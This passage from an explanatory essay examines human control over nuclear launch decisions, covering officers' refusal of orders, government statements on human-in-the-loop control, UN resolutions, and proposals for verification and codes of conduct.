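Such refusals are worth having, but unlike a person's, they are under the owners' control. A lock enforces a rule that its owners chose and can remove. The "good German" argument is mostly concerned with refusals the owners do not want, as when a leader has panicked or means to commit a crime. Such a leader would have good reason to have the rule deleted first.

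A government can also remove reluctant officers, as it did with Hering, but it has to find them one at a time, and they can talk to newspapers and Congress. A single software update could remove the ability to refuse orders from every automated launcher on the same night, and few people would know. A machine's refusal therefore works best as a protection against error, and a person is still needed to guard against misuse by the machine's owner.

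### When the refusal is wrong

The value of being able to refuse an order depends on whether people refuse the right ones. Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, so he could easily have been wrong, and a different officer might refuse a justified order out of fear, exhaustion or sympathy with the enemy.

Suppose that 95% of launch orders are right, and that carrying out a wrong one does ten times as much harm as refusing a right one. An officer who refuses 10% of all orders, right or wrong, does about twice as much harm as good. An officer who refuses 30% of the wrong orders and 3% of the right ones does about five times as much good as harm. The figures are invented, but they show that freedom to refuse does little good unless the officer has some way to tell wrong orders from right ones.

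Nobody can undo a wrongful launch, but a superior can also make up for a wrongful refusal. The superior can repeat the order, send it to another crew or rely on submarines that the attack has not touched. This reply is weaker for a state that will lose its few missiles in ten minutes, and such a state has the best case for limiting refusals.

A more principled worry is that letting officers stop orders would weaken civilian control, since most democracies do not want officers choosing which policies to carry out. Limiting the power to specific grounds would address much of this worry. An officer could have the right to stop an order because the warning looked false or the order looked plainly unlawful, but not because he disliked the war. He would also have a duty to report the decision at once to someone with the authority to decide.

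### A choice that is in fact possible

The Nuremberg judges wrote their test to decide whom to punish. It also works for judging the design of a launch system, because it depends on whether the person in the chain could really have chosen otherwise.

A person can choose to refuse an order only if they know enough to doubt it, which neither American launch crews nor the officers in Perimeter's bunker could count on. The refusal must also change something, and the person must be able to survive it, at least professionally. That last condition can fail even for senior officials. Robert McNamara told Gilinsky that as defence secretary he would not have approved using nuclear weapons against a conventional Soviet attack in Europe, although declared American policy was to use them. He had never told President Kennedy because he was afraid of seeming weak.

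A person without these freedoms may be worse than useless. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer with thirty seconds to approve a recommendation he can't check would be in that position. In practice, the machine would have made the decision, but its owners could still blame the officer.

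## What governments have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons or over decisions to use them. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, quotes statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. Most of these promises would rule out a launch without human involvement, but not one in which people approved a machine's recommendation without checking it.

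### The decision and the steps around it

The statements use two main formulas. In one, people control "the decision" to use nuclear weapons, which covers only the leader's choice. In the other, people control all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision. "Informing" adds the sensors, the assessment of the warning and the briefing, and "executing" adds the transmission of the order and the crews.

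The difference matters because armed forces want AI largely to inform decisions. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyse vast amounts of data, according to a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association. Under the first formula, software could do all the analysis behind a warning without anyone checking it, as long as the president made the final choice.

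France, the United Kingdom and the United States used the broader formula in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They described human control as long-standing policy, so they may not have intended to change anything. They also left themselves free to decide which actions are critical. A satellite's first detection of a missile is critical to informing the president, but machines have handled detection for decades. Presumably the governments either don't count detection as a critical action or think it is enough for a person to become involved later.

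Presidents Biden and Xi used the narrower wording in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their joint statement did not cancel the broader American promise of 2022, but China has not made that promise, and the statement gives no assurance about automation in Chinese warning systems.

### What each text would allow

| Text | What people must do or control | What it would still allow |
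|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Hasty approval of a machine's output at every step |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Fully automatic warning, briefing and transmission |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Act to carry out the president's decision | Fully automatic warning and briefing |
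| China's white paper, November 2025 | Take ultimate responsibility and control "all relevant weapons systems" | Perhaps an automatic launch that leaders had authorised beforehand |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Fully automatic warning and briefing |
| US national report, 2026 | Be "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decision | One person at each stage, approving within seconds |
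| Russian national report, 2026 | Play "a decisive role" | Perimeter, perhaps even without officers in the bunker |

In section 1638, Congress declared that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. This protects the crews' role better than the Biden–Xi statement does, because it calls for someone to act before a missile can launch. An American dead hand would probably conflict with it, even if the president had approved the machine's responses in advance. But the clause does not cover the warning or the briefing, and courts can enforce little in a policy statement about what "should" happen.

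Some members of Congress had wanted a firmer rule, with the legal force that a statement of policy lacks. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and two colleagues introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for a launch, with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. The bill lapsed without becoming law when that Congress ended in January 2025.

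In its national report to the 2026 review conference, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of existing policy, and "in all cases" is stronger than anything in the 2022 paper. But the administration left out that paper's words "all actions critical to". The omission may just be loose drafting, but read strictly, the new wording requires a person at some point in informing and at some point in executing, rather than at every critical action.

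The American formula also covers decisions to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use, so it treats stopping the same as starting. A second-thought step should make a launch harder to start and easier to stop. If software could cancel a launch because the radars detected nothing, requiring a person to approve the cancellation could make the system more dangerous.

China's white paper calls it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that weapons systems remain under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The sentence does not mention nuclear weapons. A leader can also take responsibility for a launch that he never had time to consider. Preventing unauthorised actions would rule out a launch caused by a malfunction, but not one by a machine that leaders had authorised to fire.

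India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". "Decisions" could cover alert levels and targeting as well as launch. In October, Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, made a narrower statement at the UN, saying that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions".

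India's older policies may give people more opportunity for second thoughts than either statement does. India says it will not use nuclear weapons first, and since 1998 it has sponsored a UN resolution against keeping them on hair-trigger alert. If crews need hours to prepare a missile, everyone in the chain of command has time to think, even if no document mentions human control.

Russia reported in 2026 that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, with strict oversight by its highest leaders. The quotation is an unofficial machine translation, so it can't support fine distinctions. The word "judgment" is encouraging because it implies more than being present. But a leader who switched on a fully automatic Perimeter would also have used judgment, and might call his role decisive. In December 2024, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human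 control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. That objection is reasonable, but international law does not clearly define "a decisive role" either.

### Ten seconds to approve

None of these seven texts sets a minimum time for the decision, guarantees information from outside the machine, or protects anyone who refuses. The 2022 paper comes closest to setting a minimum time. In it, the three governments say their procedures allow leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis", but they give no number of minutes and don't mention the crews or the officers who assess the warning. They also offer to work on secure communications between the capitals of nuclear-weapon states. A call to the other side would give a leader information that doesn't depend on his own sensors, though the other side might lie.

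Suppose software writes a president's briefing and puts a recommended strike at the top of the list. The president approves it in ten seconds, and the crews check the code and turn their switches. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement because a person decided, and section 1638 because the crews acted. It would also satisfy the 2026 American promise if an officer had looked over the briefing. A critic could cite the 2022 paper's promise of sufficient time, but the government could answer that the president had seven minutes and chose to decide sooner.

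Something similar may already have happened in conventional war. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses press investigations of Lavender, software that Israel's army reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as targets. Anonymous sources told journalists that officers often served as a "rubber stamp". One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the person was male, although the software reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases. Officers also felt pressure from superiors to approve more targets. If these accounts are accurate, Lavender formally had a human in the loop, since people could reject its suggestions.

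Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI in nuclear early warning would give people more time. A high accuracy rate in tests doesn't show that a particular alarm is correct, so officers would have to check each one. The software may also make mistakes that no person would. Working out why it raised an alarm would take even longer. The checking could use up all the time that faster processing saved.

Officers can compare an alarm with a separate radar reading much faster than they can understand a neural network, so a guarantee that they will have independent information could partly make up for short warning times.

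No government promises its crews a right to refuse, because none wants to announce that they may decline a valid order. A government could more easily promise not to punish officers who report in good faith that a warning looks false.

### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that went further than most of these promises. In it, member states demanded human control and oversight over all nuclear command, control and communications. They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control, and to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

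The resolution does not require a minimum time, independent information or a right to refuse either. It asks states to describe their measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so a government could withhold nearly everything. Although it uses the word "demands", such a resolution is not legally binding.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the text in November by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. The nuclear text was much more divisive than a broader resolution on military AI, which passed the committee by 166 to 5. *Global Governance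 of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) says that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the nuclear resolution or abstained, and calls this unsurprising. China therefore did not support the resolution, although the preamble cites China's joint statement with the United States as an example for others.

The three governments that wrote the broad formula in 2022 thus voted against a demand for human control, though this doesn't show that they plan to automate a launch. They had promised human control over the actions they consider critical, while the Assembly wanted it over entire systems, including parts such as message routing where a person could do little. They may also have objected to states without nuclear weapons telling them how to run theirs. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes the resolution as a cautious move limited by rivalry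 and by this division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

The NPT review conference, which could have produced a text that both groups accepted, ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The American and Russian reports therefore remain separate national statements, with no agreed conference document to reconcile their wording. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also ended without consensus.

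At a U.N. conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The president of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons said it had still influenced them, but her examples were British and French measures for people affected by nuclear tests.

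### From principle to procedure

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions people must oversee. Some may mean a human in the loop and others a human on the loop. Governments also define nuclear command, control and communications differently, so two of them could sign the same commitment and apply it to different equipment. The American definition covers everything from awareness of an attack to the management of forces, while in China the term refers mainly to software and applications.

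Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states first identify the features of AI they would find destabilising in each other's systems. They could then agree on principles for accountability and reliability testing, backed by technical standards and oversight. This order seems sensible because governments can discuss a dangerous feature without revealing whether they have it. For example, they might agree that software should always label any estimate it substitutes for a missing radar reading.

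A country can also act alone. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy fellow proposes a standard way for the United States to assess AI before using it in nuclear systems. Testers would measure how often the software invents information, attack it as an enemy might, and see how it works with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The test with operators would come closest to showing whether a person can catch the software's mistakes.

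Under this plan, the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would lead the assessments. They understand the systems best, but they also want to use them, and a failed test would delay their own work. The memo suggests adding AI specialists to the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body that coordinates American warhead and delivery programmes. The specialists would add expertise but would still come from the Defense Department. Congress could ask for an outside review with access to the classified results.

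Amoroso and colleagues want three kinds of rules, covering the design of systems, the responsibilities of each commander and training against automation bias. Clear responsibilities would make it harder for officials to blame the machine. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty but would accept national doctrine and military manuals. Officers are more likely to have read a manual than a treaty.

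*The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* proposes a non-binding code, like the Hague Code of Conduct on missile proliferation, because a treaty on nuclear command and control seems remote. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the political principle of human control into operational safeguards.

A code would need rules specific enough for violations to be identified, or it would be another general promise. For example, it could forbid officers from counting software as a second sensor when the software rereads the first sensor's data, and require them to record their own judgement first. An auditor with the right clearance could check after an exercise whether officers had followed both rules, but could not do the same for a promise of "human control and involvement".

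### Verification and secrecy

Foreign governments could not easily check these promises. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person has to approve a launch. An inspector who saw the approval button might not know about a second program that bypassed it, and engineers could change the software after the inspector left. The Federation of American Scientists memo also warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control. Governments have little existing arms control to build on, since the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in 2026. Even perfect inspection would show only that an officer had pressed the button, not whether he had understood the warning.

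A government can falsely claim to keep people in the launch chain as easily as it can falsely claim to have removed them. But verification matters less here than for limits on warheads. Secretly building extra warheads may give a state an advantage over a rival that keeps its promise, while secretly removing its officers mainly makes it more likely to start a war by mistake. A state therefore has a reason to keep its officers in place even if its rival does not. This reasoning is weakest for a state that fears an attack on its leaders or expects to lose its missiles on the ground, because it has the most to gain from cheating. Its neighbours would have the most reason to want proof.

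The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. If a government announced that it would never launch within five minutes of an alert, an attacker could plan to destroy its command posts in four. But the United States already says publicly that it normally requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. An enemy could respond by attacking the radars, though it would probably want to do that anyway. Publishing rules about training or what a screen must show would reveal even less.

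At the end of 1999, American and Russian officers monitored missile-warning data together at a temporary centre in Colorado, in case the change to the year 2000 caused computer errors. The arrangement gave the Russians another source to consult if their own screens showed an attack, but it gave neither country a way to verify how the other would decide to launch. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.
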